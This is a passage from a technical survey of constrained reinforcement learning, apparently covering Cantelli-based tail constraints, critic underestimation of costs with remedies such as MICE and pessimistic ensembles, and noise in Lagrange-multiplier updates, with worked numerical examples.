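Canary, the extension of CPO that Tangri and Calliess propose, enforces Cantelli's bound. Its two constraints are

B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − J_C)² ≤ 0 and J_C ≤ ℓ

CPO needs a constraint that it can express as a sum of costs over steps, and a variance is not such a sum. The expected square of the cost return is, because without discounting

G² = Σ_t (c_t² + 2 y_t c_t)

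where y_t is the cost accumulated before step t. If an episode has two steps with costs 3 and 4, the terms are 9 and 16 + 24, which add up to 49, the square of 7. Canary adds y_t to the state so that a critic can predict this sum. When no nearby policy can bring the mean below ℓ, the update lowers the mean as far as possible. When the mean is reachable but B ≤ 0 is not, the update reduces B.

The argument for so strict a constraint concerns noise. An episode affects the estimate of a tail constraint only if the statistic behind that constraint is nonzero for the episode. Let q be the probability of this. For a gradient estimated without a critic, Tangri and Calliess show that

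relative variance = R/(qN) − 1/N

where R is the mean square of the contributions from these episodes divided by the square of their mean. If R stays bounded, the relative variance is of order 1/(qN). The table gives the expected number of contributing episodes for N = 1,000, ε = 0.02, a violation probability p of 0.01, and some cost in every episode, so that the share f of episodes with any cost is 1.

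| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | cost above ℓ | order 1/(pN) | 10 |
| CVaR | cost above VaR_ε | order 1/(εN) | 20 |
| Cantelli | any cost | order 1/(fN) | 1,000 |

As ε shrinks, and p with it, the noise in the first two estimates grows without limit, while the noise in the third does not change. This holds for a fixed policy and under four assumptions:

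- The limit ℓ and the value-at-risk are both positive, and no single cost value has positive probability exactly at the value-at-risk. In effect this requires f > ε.
- R and similar ratios stay below a constant that does not depend on p, ε or f.
- The mean and the mean square, which both enter B, do not nearly cancel each other.
- The slack in each constraint stays in proportion to the part of the constraint that comes from samples. Without this, the relative variance of the constraint value would be infinite for any method at the boundary, where the value is zero.

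The assumption about slack matters for CVaR. If costs have a maximum and the slack stays fixed, the relative variance of the constraint value can shrink as ε goes to zero, because the worst episodes all have nearly the same cost. The relative variance of the gradient does not shrink in this case.

The assumption about R excludes an important case. Suppose every trip costs 20 except one in a hundred, which costs 2,000. Every trip has some cost, so f = 1 and the Cantelli estimate seems to use all the data. But the rare trips account for 99% of the mean square, and its relative variance is about 97/N, close to the 99/N for an indicator of the rare trip. A small cost on every trip therefore raises f to 1 without adding information about the rare harm. The Cantelli estimate has an advantage only when costs vary smoothly, like energy use, so that ordinary episodes help to estimate the spread.

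The advantage disappears when costs are sparse. If f ≤ ε, the value-at-risk is zero, and the CVaR and Cantelli estimates both use the episodes with nonzero cost. The delivery robot's trips cost either 0 or 100, so the indicator also depends on those episodes for any limit ℓ between 0 and 100.

Tangri and Calliess also found that, on a small grid task, the relative variance rose for the indicator and CVaR constraints as ε fell but stayed flat for Cantelli's, even though all three methods used critics for their gradients. A critic that predicts the whole distribution of future costs can retain information about the tail from earlier batches, but it also introduces errors. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), training such a critic with an optimiser that adds random noise destabilised the predicted quantiles, which led to inaccurate CVaR estimates and violated constraints. A standard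 optimiser avoided these problems.

### The Canary experiment

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other methods at ε = 0.02, using 30 random seeds in each of three environments. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, and its cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal, a point robot moves toward targets among hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with costly icy tiles. Of the other methods, PPO has no constraint and CPO uses the indicator cost. CPPO constrains CVaR through a Lagrange multiplier, and CVaR-CPO constrains it with a trust region and a distributional critic.

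The violation rate in the table is the average over the second half of training, and a seed counts as safe if this average is at most 2%. Jitter is the standard deviation of the rate over the same period, in percentage points, after subtracting the variation from counting a finite number of episodes. Jitter measures how much the policy's behaviour changes, not the error of the constraint estimate.

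| Environment | Method | Violation rate | Jitter | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 0.14 | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0.42 | 0% | 203 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 2.09 | 3% | 48 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 1.68 | 0% | 123 |
| | PPO | 69.4% | 3.66 | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 0.61 | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 3.10 | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 2.22 | 47% | 7.3 |
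| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 1.18 | 87% | 6.4 |
| | PPO | 51.2% | 2.31 | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 0.71 | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 2.71 | 0% | 1.00 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 0.75 | 53% | 0.93 |
| | PPO | 30.8% | 1.97 | 0% | 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every environment, and 82 of its 90 seeds were safe. Poor tuning probably does not explain CPPO's results, since CPPO was the only method whose settings came from a search. On IcyLake, all 12 configurations in that search had violation rates between 32% and 37%.

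Canary's reward was 34% lower than CVaR-CPO's on EcoAnt and 28% lower on IcyLake, although CVaR-CPO was less safe in both. PointGoal allows a fairer comparison because the two methods had the same share of safe seeds. Canary's reward was 38% lower there, but the standard errors (0.6 for Canary and 2.0 for CVaR-CPO) are too large to be confident of the difference. Compared with unconstrained PPO, Canary's reward was 94% lower on EcoAnt and PointGoal and 33% lower on IcyLake. Part of that loss is unavoidable because PPO's policies violate the limit.

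### Lower variance or a stricter constraint

Canary's estimates are less noisy than those of the other methods, and its constraint is stricter. Either difference could explain why it was safer.

A policy that satisfied the indicator or CVaR constraint would have a violation rate of at most 2%. On EcoAnt, CPO settled at 3.0% and CVaR-CPO at 3.8%, so neither met its constraint. Noisy estimates, critic bias and the approximations in the policy update are all plausible reasons, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

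But Canary often failed to meet its own constraint too. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, all 30 seeds ended with an average B above zero. The median distance from the mean cost to the limit was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, but the constraint requires seven. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality only guarantees violation rates below about 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates were much lower because the cost distributions were much milder than the inequality's worst case. So in these two environments, the rates were below 2% entirely because the constraint is stricter than these distributions require.

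The jitter figures support this reading. CPO's violation rate on EcoAnt was fairly steady at 3.0%, so removing the jitter would not have made an average seed safe. On IcyLake, Canary and CVaR-CPO had almost the same jitter, and Canary had more safe seeds because its average violation rate was lower. On PointGoal, Canary had about half the jitter of CVaR-CPO but the same share of safe seeds.

Lower variance may still make it possible to train under such a strict constraint. In a separate test on IcyLake with 500 seeds, Tangri and Calliess varied ε. At every setting, the violation rate took about 20,000 steps to fall from 30% to 10%, and it settled at between a quarter and a half of the threshold. A direct test would lower ε for CPO and CVaR-CPO until they matched Canary's violation rate, and then compare rewards. The paper does not include this test, so the benefit of lower variance on its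 own remains unknown.

### Gaussian tails

A less strict way to get from the mean and variance to the tail is to assume that costs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) makes this assumption for returns, because CVaR then has a simple formula, and the algorithm has to compute it for every data point in every update. For costs the formula is

CVaR_ε = J_C + σ φ(z) / ε

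where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε, and φ is the normal density. At ε = 0.02 this is J_C + 2.42σ, so the mean has to be only 2.42 standard deviations below the limit instead of seven.

Assuming a Gaussian distribution can badly understate the risk of a violation. For the final Canary policies, Tangri and Calliess calculated the violation probability that a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would predict. It was of the order of 10⁻⁹ on EcoAnt and 10⁻⁷ on PointGoal, but the real rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively. Cantelli's inequality overstated the risk, which is the safer error, and was much closer. Its bound was roughly 13 times the real rate on EcoAnt and between three and four times the real rate on PointGoal.

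These errors are so large partly because the limit is five or six standard deviations from the mean, where a normal distribution has almost no probability. When the limit is closer to the mean, the errors are smaller but can still matter. They can occur even when costs are bounded, although *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* defends the light tail because a collision has a bounded penalty. For the trips that cost 20, or 200 one time in a hundred, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 65, which is within the limit of 100, but the true CVaR is 110.

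### Limits that no estimate can fix

Even an exact estimate of the tail is of little use if no good policy can meet the limit. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation tasks with many hazards, in 38 training runs. As the constraints tightened, reward fell toward zero, but on the main task the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, against a budget of 25. One method set its multiplier from the CVaR of the ten most recent episodes, which with ε = 0.1 is the cost of the single worst episode and therefore very noisy. But noise in tail estimates cannot be the whole explanation, because a method that added the remaining budget to the state and did not estimate the tail failed in the same way.

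On two locomotion tasks, by contrast, several methods kept the worst tenth within the budget without losing most of the reward. One of them was an ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little or were too rare to bring the worst tenth within the budget.

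## How optimisation turns noise into underestimated cost

If an algorithm picks an action or policy because its estimated cost is low, the estimate is probably too low. A low estimate can come from a low true cost or from a lucky sample, and selecting for low estimates favours both. So even if the estimation errors average zero before the choice, their variance biases the chosen estimate downward.

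### The minimum of noisy estimates

Consider a state with several actions. Let Q̂_C(a) = Q_C(a) + ε_a be the critic's estimate for action a, where the error ε_a averages zero. If a* is the action with the lowest true cost, the lowest estimate cannot exceed the estimate for a*:

min_a Q̂_C(a) ≤ Q̂_C(a*)

Taking expected values on both sides removes the error on the right:

E[min_a (Q_C(a) + ε_a)] ≤ Q_C(a*) = min_a Q_C(a)

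Suppose five actions all have a true cost of 20, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of five standard normal variables is −1.163 on average, so the lowest estimate averages 20 − 5 × 1.163 = 14.2, although the true cost of whichever action the algorithm picks is 20. The table gives the average lowest estimate for other numbers of actions, and for errors half as large, which require four times as much data.

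| Actions, each with true cost 20 | Errors of 5 | Errors of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.2 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 13.7 |

The bias is large here because the actions have equal true costs, so the errors alone determine which action has the lowest estimate. If four of the five actions had a true cost of 40 instead, the lowest estimate would be too low by less than 0.02 on average. The bias also requires errors that differ between actions, since an error that all actions share does not affect the choice.

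Q-learning, which learns the value of the best action in each state, takes this minimum in every update when it is used to reduce cost. Its target for Q_C(s, a) is c + γ min_{a′} Q̂_C(s′, a′), so an estimate that is too low in one state lowers the targets for the states that lead to it. If every minimum is 0.1 too low, the accumulated bias is 0.1γ/(1 − γ), or 9.9 at γ = 0.99.

### Selection by apparent feasibility

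Choosing between whole policies has the same effect, even without a critic. The delivery robot with a true cost of 30 appears within budget in 28% of its batches of 30 trips. In those batches, the measured cost averages 20, a third below the true cost.

Trying more policies makes a mistake much more likely. If training produces ten policies with a true cost of 30 and we test each on 30 trips, there is a 96% chance that at least one passes. A policy with a true cost of 40 passes only about 4% of the time, but among fifty such policies there is an 89% chance that at least one passes.

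Selecting by reward makes an unsafe choice more likely when riskier behaviour has higher rewards. Suppose 50 candidates have a true cost of 20, and another 50 have a true cost of 30 but higher rewards. About 38 of the first group and 14 of the second will pass. Only 27% of the candidates that pass are unsafe, but the one with the highest reward will be unsafe.

The plain multiplier update avoids this bias because it measures each new policy on a new batch, whose errors had no influence on the choice of policy. The bias appears when the same data serve both to choose a policy and to judge it, as in CPO's check of a proposed update. A developer does the same by keeping the checkpoint with the highest reward among those whose training cost was within the budget. (Held-out safety tests, which a later section covers, use fresh episodes for this reason.)

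### Measured underestimation and the MICE method

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, attribute many violations during training to cost critics whose predictions are too low. They tested the critics of CPO and of PID Lagrangian, the method of Stooke and colleagues that adds two control terms to the multiplier update. For various states, they compared the critic's prediction with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The predictions were consistently too low for both methods in several environments. Even if the discounted cost of a single episode had a standard deviation of 40, the average would have a standard error of only 1.3, so the underestimation is well supported, although the paper shows its size only as curves.

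Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), raises the estimates near known hazards. It keeps a memory of the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. A fixed random matrix compresses each state s into a shorter vector f(s), which roughly preserves the distances between states. For every new state, MICE finds the ten nearest stored states s_i and computes an intrinsic cost from them:

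c_I(s) = √( Σ_i ξ / (‖f(s) − f(s_i)‖² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

A state that coincides with ten stored states has an intrinsic cost of √10, or about 3.2. A state at distance 1 from all ten has an intrinsic cost of about 0.1. MICE normalises these values and trains the critic on c + βc_I instead of on the cost c alone.

The weight β is the means of bias correction. If e_n is the critic's estimate minus the true value at update n, and α is the critic's step size, then

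β_{n+1} = max(0, γⁿ(β_n − αe_n / c_I))

An estimate that is too low makes e_n negative and raises β, and one that is too high lowers β. The true value is unknown, so MICE uses the discounted cost along sampled trajectories instead. The factor γⁿ shrinks β toward zero during training, and the proof that MICE converges to the correct values relies on this. The proof also assumes that a table stores the values and that the learner visits every state and action infinitely often. An ordinary cost critic also converges under those conditions, so the proof does not show that MICE is more accurate during training.

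Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They used a cost limit of 25, six random seeds and 10 million steps per run. The critic's error moved close to zero, and constraint violations fell while rewards were similar to or higher than those of the other methods. On the running tasks, they report no violations during training. MICE kept to the limit about as well as Saute and Simmer, two methods built for zero violations, and earned more reward. Gao and colleagues present these results as learning curves without a table of final costs, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

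The drop in violations could also have another explanation. MICE has the same guarantee as CPO, but with d − I in place of the budget d, where I is the new policy's expected discounted intrinsic cost, weighted by β. MICE therefore works like CPO with a lower budget, which would reduce violations even if the critic had already been accurate.

Gao and colleagues address this objection by replacing the intrinsic cost with fixed constants of 3, 5 and 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so they conclude that MICE does more than add caution. But a constant cancels from the cost advantages, so it cannot steer the policy away from any particular place. The experiment shows that the location of the extra cost matters, but not whether MICE works by correcting an underestimate or by penalising the area around hazards, which could help even with an accurate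 critic.

### Whether minimisation explains the gap

For actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a critic together, Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3, a widely used algorithm that improves the policy by following the critic's gradient. Starting from the current policy, let π be the policy that one small update would reach by following the true cost, and π̂ the policy that it reaches by following the critic. Averaged over states,

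Q̂_C(π̂) ≤ Q̂_C(π) ≤ Q_C(π) ≤ Q_C(π̂)

The first inequality holds because π̂ moves toward actions with low estimates, and the last holds because π moves toward actions with low true cost. The middle inequality is an assumption, and an unbiased critic satisfies it with equality. The critic therefore underestimates the cost of the policy trained on its estimates.

This argument does not apply to CPO or PID Lagrangian, the methods for which Gao and colleagues measured the gap. These methods fit a state-value critic V_C, compute cost advantages from sampled steps and then collect new episodes with the updated policy. They do not take a minimum over actions, and the sampling errors in the new episodes are independent of the errors that shaped the update. Selection can make the predicted effect of an update too favourable, but it does not explain why V_C is still too low after the critic has learned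 from new episodes.

Minimisation is a more natural explanation for underestimated cost in off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies and often improve the policy through the critic's gradient. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* lists bias in the estimated cumulative cost as one of the causes of constraint violations in these methods.

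It is also unclear how much harm a low V_C does. CPO and PID Lagrangian normally compare the budget with the average cost of sampled episodes, and the critic affects only the advantages. Suppose a robot can move, at no immediate cost, from an aisle with a future cost of 20 to the edge of a hazard with a future cost of 40. Without discounting, the cost advantage of the move is about 20. An equal error in both places would cancel, but if the critic is 10 too low only near the hazard, the difference falls to 30 − 20 = 10, and the policy update penalises the move half as much as it should. Underestimation therefore does harm when it is concentrated near hazards. Gao and colleagues assume that it is, but they plot the gap against training time and do not compare dangerous states with safe ones.

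### Other reasons for a low estimate

A critic's predictions usually start near zero and approach the true values gradually. MICE includes an appendix lemma in which each update multiplies the initial error by 1 − α, and notes that a random starting value in a high-cost region is probably below the true value. With a true cost of 20, a starting value of 0 and α = 0.1, the estimate after ten updates is 13.0. Bootstrapping, in which the critic learns from its own predictions for later states, slows learning further because those predictions also start too low.

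A critic that lags behind the policy underestimates the true cost while that cost is rising and overestimates it while it is falling. Lag alone can therefore explain a persistent underestimate only if the true cost rose throughout the measured runs.

Some cost critics underestimate by design. In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) train a cost critic on the expected value over the policy's next action, which also avoids taking a minimum. To prevent overestimates, however, they penalise the square of the critic's output. Minimising (q − y)² + κq² for a target y gives q = y/(1 + κ), which turns a target of 30 into 27.3 at κ = 0.1. They also cap the predicted future cost at the budget before using it to weight the reward. With a budget of 25, a predicted cost of 60 at the start of an episode therefore counts as 25. Under their formula, this reduces the reward to zero but does not make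 it negative.

Rare costs are another candidate. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, study critics that predict γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ_N, and the estimate averages K trajectories, they prove that the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ_N / √K + (ln γ)² σ_N² / γ^μ

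Under mild assumptions, a safer policy has a larger mean and a larger spread, so the bound grows as violations become rarer. Yang and colleagues call this the safety paradox. At γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the bound is 9% for a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and 764% for a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100.

The average of K trajectories converges to the true value as K grows, but the bound's second term does not shrink, so the bound overstates the error. It also limits only the size of the error, not its direction. An average of complete trajectories is unbiased however rare the events are, but rare events could still bias a neural network's estimate if training stops early or gives large errors less weight.

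*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* shows how to separate such causes. In this paper, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) train teams of agents on episodes that a learned world model simulates. They prove that the gap between real and simulated cost over H steps is exactly

Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t (B_c(t) + γB_V(t))

B_c is the average error in the predicted cost of the current step. B_V is the error in predicting the next state, measured by its effect on the remaining cost. If the return ends in a critic's prediction, the critic's error at that point adds one more term.

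The model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. In a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight soldiers, the cost was the number of soldiers lost and the limit was zero. Over 14 steps, the simulated cost was 0.73 and the real cost was 1.08. The error in predicting each step's cost was less than 1% of the real cost, and the error in predicting the next state had the right sign to explain the gap. Selection may also contribute, because a policy trained on simulated cost will favour behaviour whose cost the model underestimates.

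Such a bias also affects the multiplier. When Shmueli and Shperberg updated the multiplier from simulated cost, it reached 0.22 after 100,000 steps, compared with 0.54 when they used measured cost. The team lost 2.49 soldiers per battle with simulated cost and 2.05 with measured cost, but this difference could be due to chance, since there were three runs of each and the standard deviations were above 0.4.

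No comparable breakdown exists for CPO and PID Lagrangian. The possible causes predict different patterns, so an experiment could tell them apart:

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Choosing by low estimates | Cost too low and reward too high, with both gaps smaller for larger batches |
| Lag behind the policy | Cost too low while it rises and too high while it falls |
| Starting near zero | Cost and positive reward both too low, with both gaps closing if the policy stays fixed |
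| Bootstrapping | A smaller gap if the critic learns from complete cost returns |
| Rare costs | Estimates too low in most batches and far too high in a few |
| Penalty or cap on the critic | A gap that remains with a fixed policy and unlimited data |

Gao and colleagues trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction, reversing TD3's remedy for overestimated rewards. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The result is weak evidence about the cause of the underestimation, because taking the higher of two noisy estimates raises the average whatever made them low. If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 5, it adds 2.8 on average.

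### Actions that the data hardly contain

Online training tends to correct a cost estimate that is too low, because the policy tries the action and incurs its real cost. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, so this correction never happens. The new policy may prefer actions that the behaviour policy, which collected the data, rarely took, and the critic has to extrapolate the cost of these actions.

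Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost then favours actions with the least data. Suppose five actions each have a true cost of 20. Four have estimates with a standard deviation of 1, and the fifth, which has a hundredth as much data as each of the others, has an estimate with a standard deviation of 10. The fifth action has the lowest estimate in about 46% of datasets, and in those datasets its estimated cost averages 11.4.

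One remedy is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, prove that if the KL divergence between the two policies is at most D in each direction and in every state, then

J_C(new) ≤ J_C(behaviour) + (c_max + γA)√(2D) / (1 − γ)²

c_max is the highest cost of a single step, and A is the largest expected cost advantage, over all states, of the behaviour policy's actions relative to the new policy. Guo and colleagues interpret the bound as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, but it allows the new policy to have a higher cost. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, A = 0 and D = 0.01, the added term is about 1,400, which is far above 100, the highest discounted cost any policy can have. Staying close to the data also helps little if the behaviour policy was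 unsafe.

Another remedy raises the cost where data are sparse. Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the cost of each state-action pair by 1 + α/√n, where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. With α = 1, the factor is 1.5 for four occurrences and 1.05 for four hundred. In a random environment with 50 states and 4 actions, the ten largest errors of an existing method fell on pairs with relatively large factors. For continuous states, which almost never repeat exactly, they group the data into clusters and penalise the clusters whose points are most spread out.

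### Pessimistic ensembles of cost critics

An ensemble gives a different measure of uncertainty. Several critics learn from the same data but start from different random weights, and often from different subsamples. Where the data are plentiful, their predictions tend to agree, and where data are scarce they tend to differ. An upper confidence bound adds a multiple of this disagreement to the average prediction:

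U_C(s, a) = mean of the critics' predictions + κ × their standard deviation

Suppose the budget is 25, κ = 2, and five critics predict the total cost of two policies. For the first policy they predict 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21, which gives an upper bound of 21.4. For the second they predict 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25, which gives an upper bound of 27.6. Both policies have an average prediction of 20, but only the first counts as safe.

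A pessimistic algorithm therefore accepts a policy only if its average prediction is at most d − κ × (standard deviation). For κ above zero, these policies are a subset of those that the average alone would accept. The subset shrinks as κ grows, losing the least familiar policies first. If κ is too large, the algorithm may reject every policy, including safe ones.

The right κ depends on how many alternatives the algorithm compares. In the earlier example with five actions and errors of 5, adding κ × 5 to each estimate removes the average bias at κ = 1.16. At κ = 2, the lowest upper bound averages 24.2, above the true cost of 20. With a hundred actions, the same κ gives an average of 17.5, which is too low. A continuous action space has no fixed number of alternatives, so κ is normally tuned.

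Pessimism has another drawback in online learning, where the agent may never try an action whose cost it overestimates and so may collect no new data to correct the estimate. Gao and colleagues mention this avoidance as an advantage, because it limits how far an overestimate can spread to other states.

For small environments with a finite number of states and actions, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, combine pessimistic cost estimates with optimistic reward estimates and guarantee that no episode violates the constraint. In this setting, the width of the confidence bound can be calculated from visit counts. Disagreement between neural networks has no such link to the true error, because critics trained on the same data can all be wrong by the same amount.

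### A cost model that misses the danger

Shared error is most serious when the dataset does not contain the unsafe event. Shmueli and Shperberg describe a one-step problem in which the cost model misses an unsafe action. The multiplier then grows without limit while the policy stays unsafe.

The delivery robot can illustrate this. Suppose that it chooses between a main route that earns 10 and never leads to a collision, and a shortcut that earns 12 and leads to a collision on 40% of trips. The true costs are 0 and 40, but the cost model predicts 0 for both. The policy update compares these scores:

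main route: 10 − λ × 0 = 10

shortcut: 12 − λ × 0 = 12

The robot takes the shortcut at every value of λ. If the multiplier update uses the measured cost of 40, a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.15 per update. Starting from zero, it reaches 150 after 1,000 updates. The larger multiplier does not change the policy, because the estimate of ∇J_C in the policy gradient ∇J_R − λ∇J_C is zero.

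Raising λ can make up for a cost that the model severely underestimates, but not for one that it misses entirely. If the model predicted a cost of 0.1 for the shortcut, which is too low by a factor of 400, the main route would have the higher score once λ exceeded 20, after 134 updates.

Shmueli and Shperberg prove that, over K updates, the average measured cost exceeds the budget by at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). In the example, this bound is 150/(0.01 × 1,000) = 15, which equals the true violation. The bound guarantees that the constraint is satisfied in the long run only if λ grows sublinearly in K, but here it grows linearly.

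This also happens when the model predicts the same nonzero cost for both routes, for example because the robot's sensors do not register the obstacle that makes the shortcut dangerous. The cost advantages are then zero too. A real network will produce small random differences instead of exact zeros, and a very large λ can magnify them until the policy follows noise.

In online training with informative sensors, this problem is usually temporary, because every collision on the shortcut becomes training data for the critic. A gradient computed directly from cost returns avoids it, since each collision counts against the route the robot took on that trip. The problem can persist with an offline dataset that contains no collisions, or with a world model whose internal state leaves out the relevant feature.

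The remedies for underestimation do not help in those cases. The memory in MICE contains no states near the event, so the intrinsic cost there is close to zero. Cho and Sun's method multiplies the recorded cost, which is zero, so the result is also zero. If all members of an ensemble predict zero, there is no disagreement to add to the estimate. The learner needs either data that include the event or a cost that the designer specifies by hand. Yang and colleagues collect such data by training a second policy to violate the constraint, which is acceptable in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

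## How noise accumulates in the Lagrange multiplier

A cost model with a consistent error can drive the Lagrange multiplier far from its correct value. Errors that average to zero can too, because each batch's error stays in the multiplier until later errors or a change in the policy's true cost cancels it.

### A running sum of errors

Let e_j = Ĵ_C,j − J_C,j be the error of batch j, where J_C,j is the true cost of the policy that produced the batch. While λ stays above zero, the running total of measured violations splits into two sums:

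λ_k = λ_0 + η Σ_{j<k} (J_C,j − d) + η Σ_{j<k} e_j

Exact measurements would leave only the first sum, so the second is noise. If the batches are independent and each error has variance v, the noise after k updates has a standard deviation of η√(kv).

For the delivery robot at p = 0.25, v is 1,875/30 = 62.5. With η = 0.035, the learning rate in SafePO's example, a typical batch error moves λ by 0.28. If the policy stayed the same for 100 batches, the typical error in λ would be 2.8, which changes the penalty for one collision by 280 units of reward. (These figures are for the plain update. Adam takes steps of a different size.)

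Each trip enters the multiplier with weight η/N, so M trips contribute noise with a standard deviation of (η/N)σ√M. For a fixed M, increasing the batch size N therefore reduces the noise unless η grows at least as fast.

This accumulation also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it in any constrained problem where an algorithm estimates the constraint from small random samples.

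### The floor at zero

When the constraint does not bind, the correct multiplier λ is zero. Because λ cannot go below zero, noise can push it above the correct value but not below, so its average stays above zero.

Hold the policy fixed at slack s > 0, so that each update adds η(e − s) before the floor applies. Let Y be the amount that the floor adds back:

λ_new = λ + η(e − s) + Y

Y is zero unless the sum would have been negative, and in that case λ_new is zero. The product of λ_new and Y is therefore always zero. After many updates the distribution of λ settles, so λ_new and λ have the same mean and the same mean square. Equal means give E[Y] = ηs. Moving Y to the left-hand side, squaring both sides and taking expected values gives

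E[λ²] + E[Y²] = E[λ²] − 2ηs E[λ] + η²(v + s²)

Since E[Y²] = Var(Y) + η²s², this rearranges to

E[λ] = ηv/(2s) − Var(Y)/(2ηs) ≤ ηv/(2s)

Queueing theorists know the inequality as Kingman's bound, because the waiting time in a queue follows the same recursion. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) apply queues to constraints, controlling the energy and handover budgets of a mobile network with "virtual queues" that set the multiplier for each budget at every time step instead of once per episode.

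If the delivery robot's most rewarding policy has a true cost of 24, one below the budget, then v = 60.8. With η = 0.035, the average multiplier is at most 0.035 × 60.8/2 = 1.06. The table compares this bound with the average multiplier that normally distributed errors would produce.

| True cost | Slack | Bound on average λ | Average λ with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
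| 22 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The bound is tight when the slack is small compared with the standard error √v, which is 7.8 in the first row. λ then rarely hits the floor, and Var(Y) is small. The distribution of λ is also close to exponential, so λ is more than twice its average about 14% of the time. Reaching this state takes on the order of v/s² updates or a few times that, which is 61 or more in the first row. At zero slack, λ never settles, and its average keeps growing with √k.

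Four times as many trips per batch would cut the bound to a quarter, and so would a step size of a quarter.

### When the policy reacts

A multiplier that is too high does harm only when the policy changes in response. The robot with a true cost of 24 then gives up reward to avoid collisions that the budget allows.

The policy's response to the multiplier also limits the error. A higher multiplier lowers the true cost, which increases the slack and pulls the multiplier back down. If the policy responds immediately, the slack is always at least s, and the noise variance is at most v, then the average multiplier stays below ηv/(2s), where η is the multiplier's step size. The average is usually well below this bound.

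When the constraint binds, a simple model shows how far noise alone moves the policy. Suppose that the true cost equals the budget at the right multiplier λ*, and falls by b for each unit that λ rises above it. With an immediate response, each update multiplies the multiplier's error by 1 − ηb and adds ηe. The variance of λ then settles at

Var(λ) = ηv / (b(2 − ηb))

For b = 20 and v = 62.5, the standard deviation of λ is 0.29 at η = 0.035 and 0.13 at η = 0.01. The standard deviation of the true cost is 20 times as large, or 5.8 and 2.6 respectively. Even at the smaller step size, the robot's true cost is above 27.6 in roughly one update out of six, although every estimate in this model is unbiased and the average policy is exactly on budget.

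### Oscillation with exact costs

A real policy takes many updates to adapt to a new multiplier, and this delay makes λ swing even without sampling error. Suppose that the right multiplier is 1, that b is again 20, and that each update closes only a tenth of the gap between the current cost and the cost that the multiplier would eventually produce. The robot starts at λ = 0.5 with a cost of 35. With η = 0.01 and exact measurements, the cost reaches the budget of 25 after 14 updates. By then λ has risen to 1.40, so the cost keeps falling, reaches 21 by update 23, and later climbs back to about 26.5.

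Stooke and colleagues derive the general form of this behaviour. If x stands for the policy's parameters and g for the excess cost, continuous updates of x and λ combine into

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0

where α is the multiplier's learning rate and dots mark derivatives over training time. This is the equation of an oscillator. The matrix A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, determines how quickly the swings die out. The equation contains no noise term.

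Delay makes λ oscillate in regular cycles, peaking about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. In the example, λ is highest just as the cost crosses the budget. Larger batches do not remove these cycles, but they do shrink the irregular movements caused by sampling noise. In practice, delay and noise interact, because each new batch error can restart an oscillation that would otherwise have died out.

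### Fresh data or large batches

Stale data is a third cause, because it biases the cost estimate used to update the multiplier toward the cost of earlier policies. If each of the last ten policies has a cost 1 lower than the one before, an average over equal amounts of data from all ten is 4.5 above the cost of the newest. The multiplier then rises too far, and the cost undershoots its limit.

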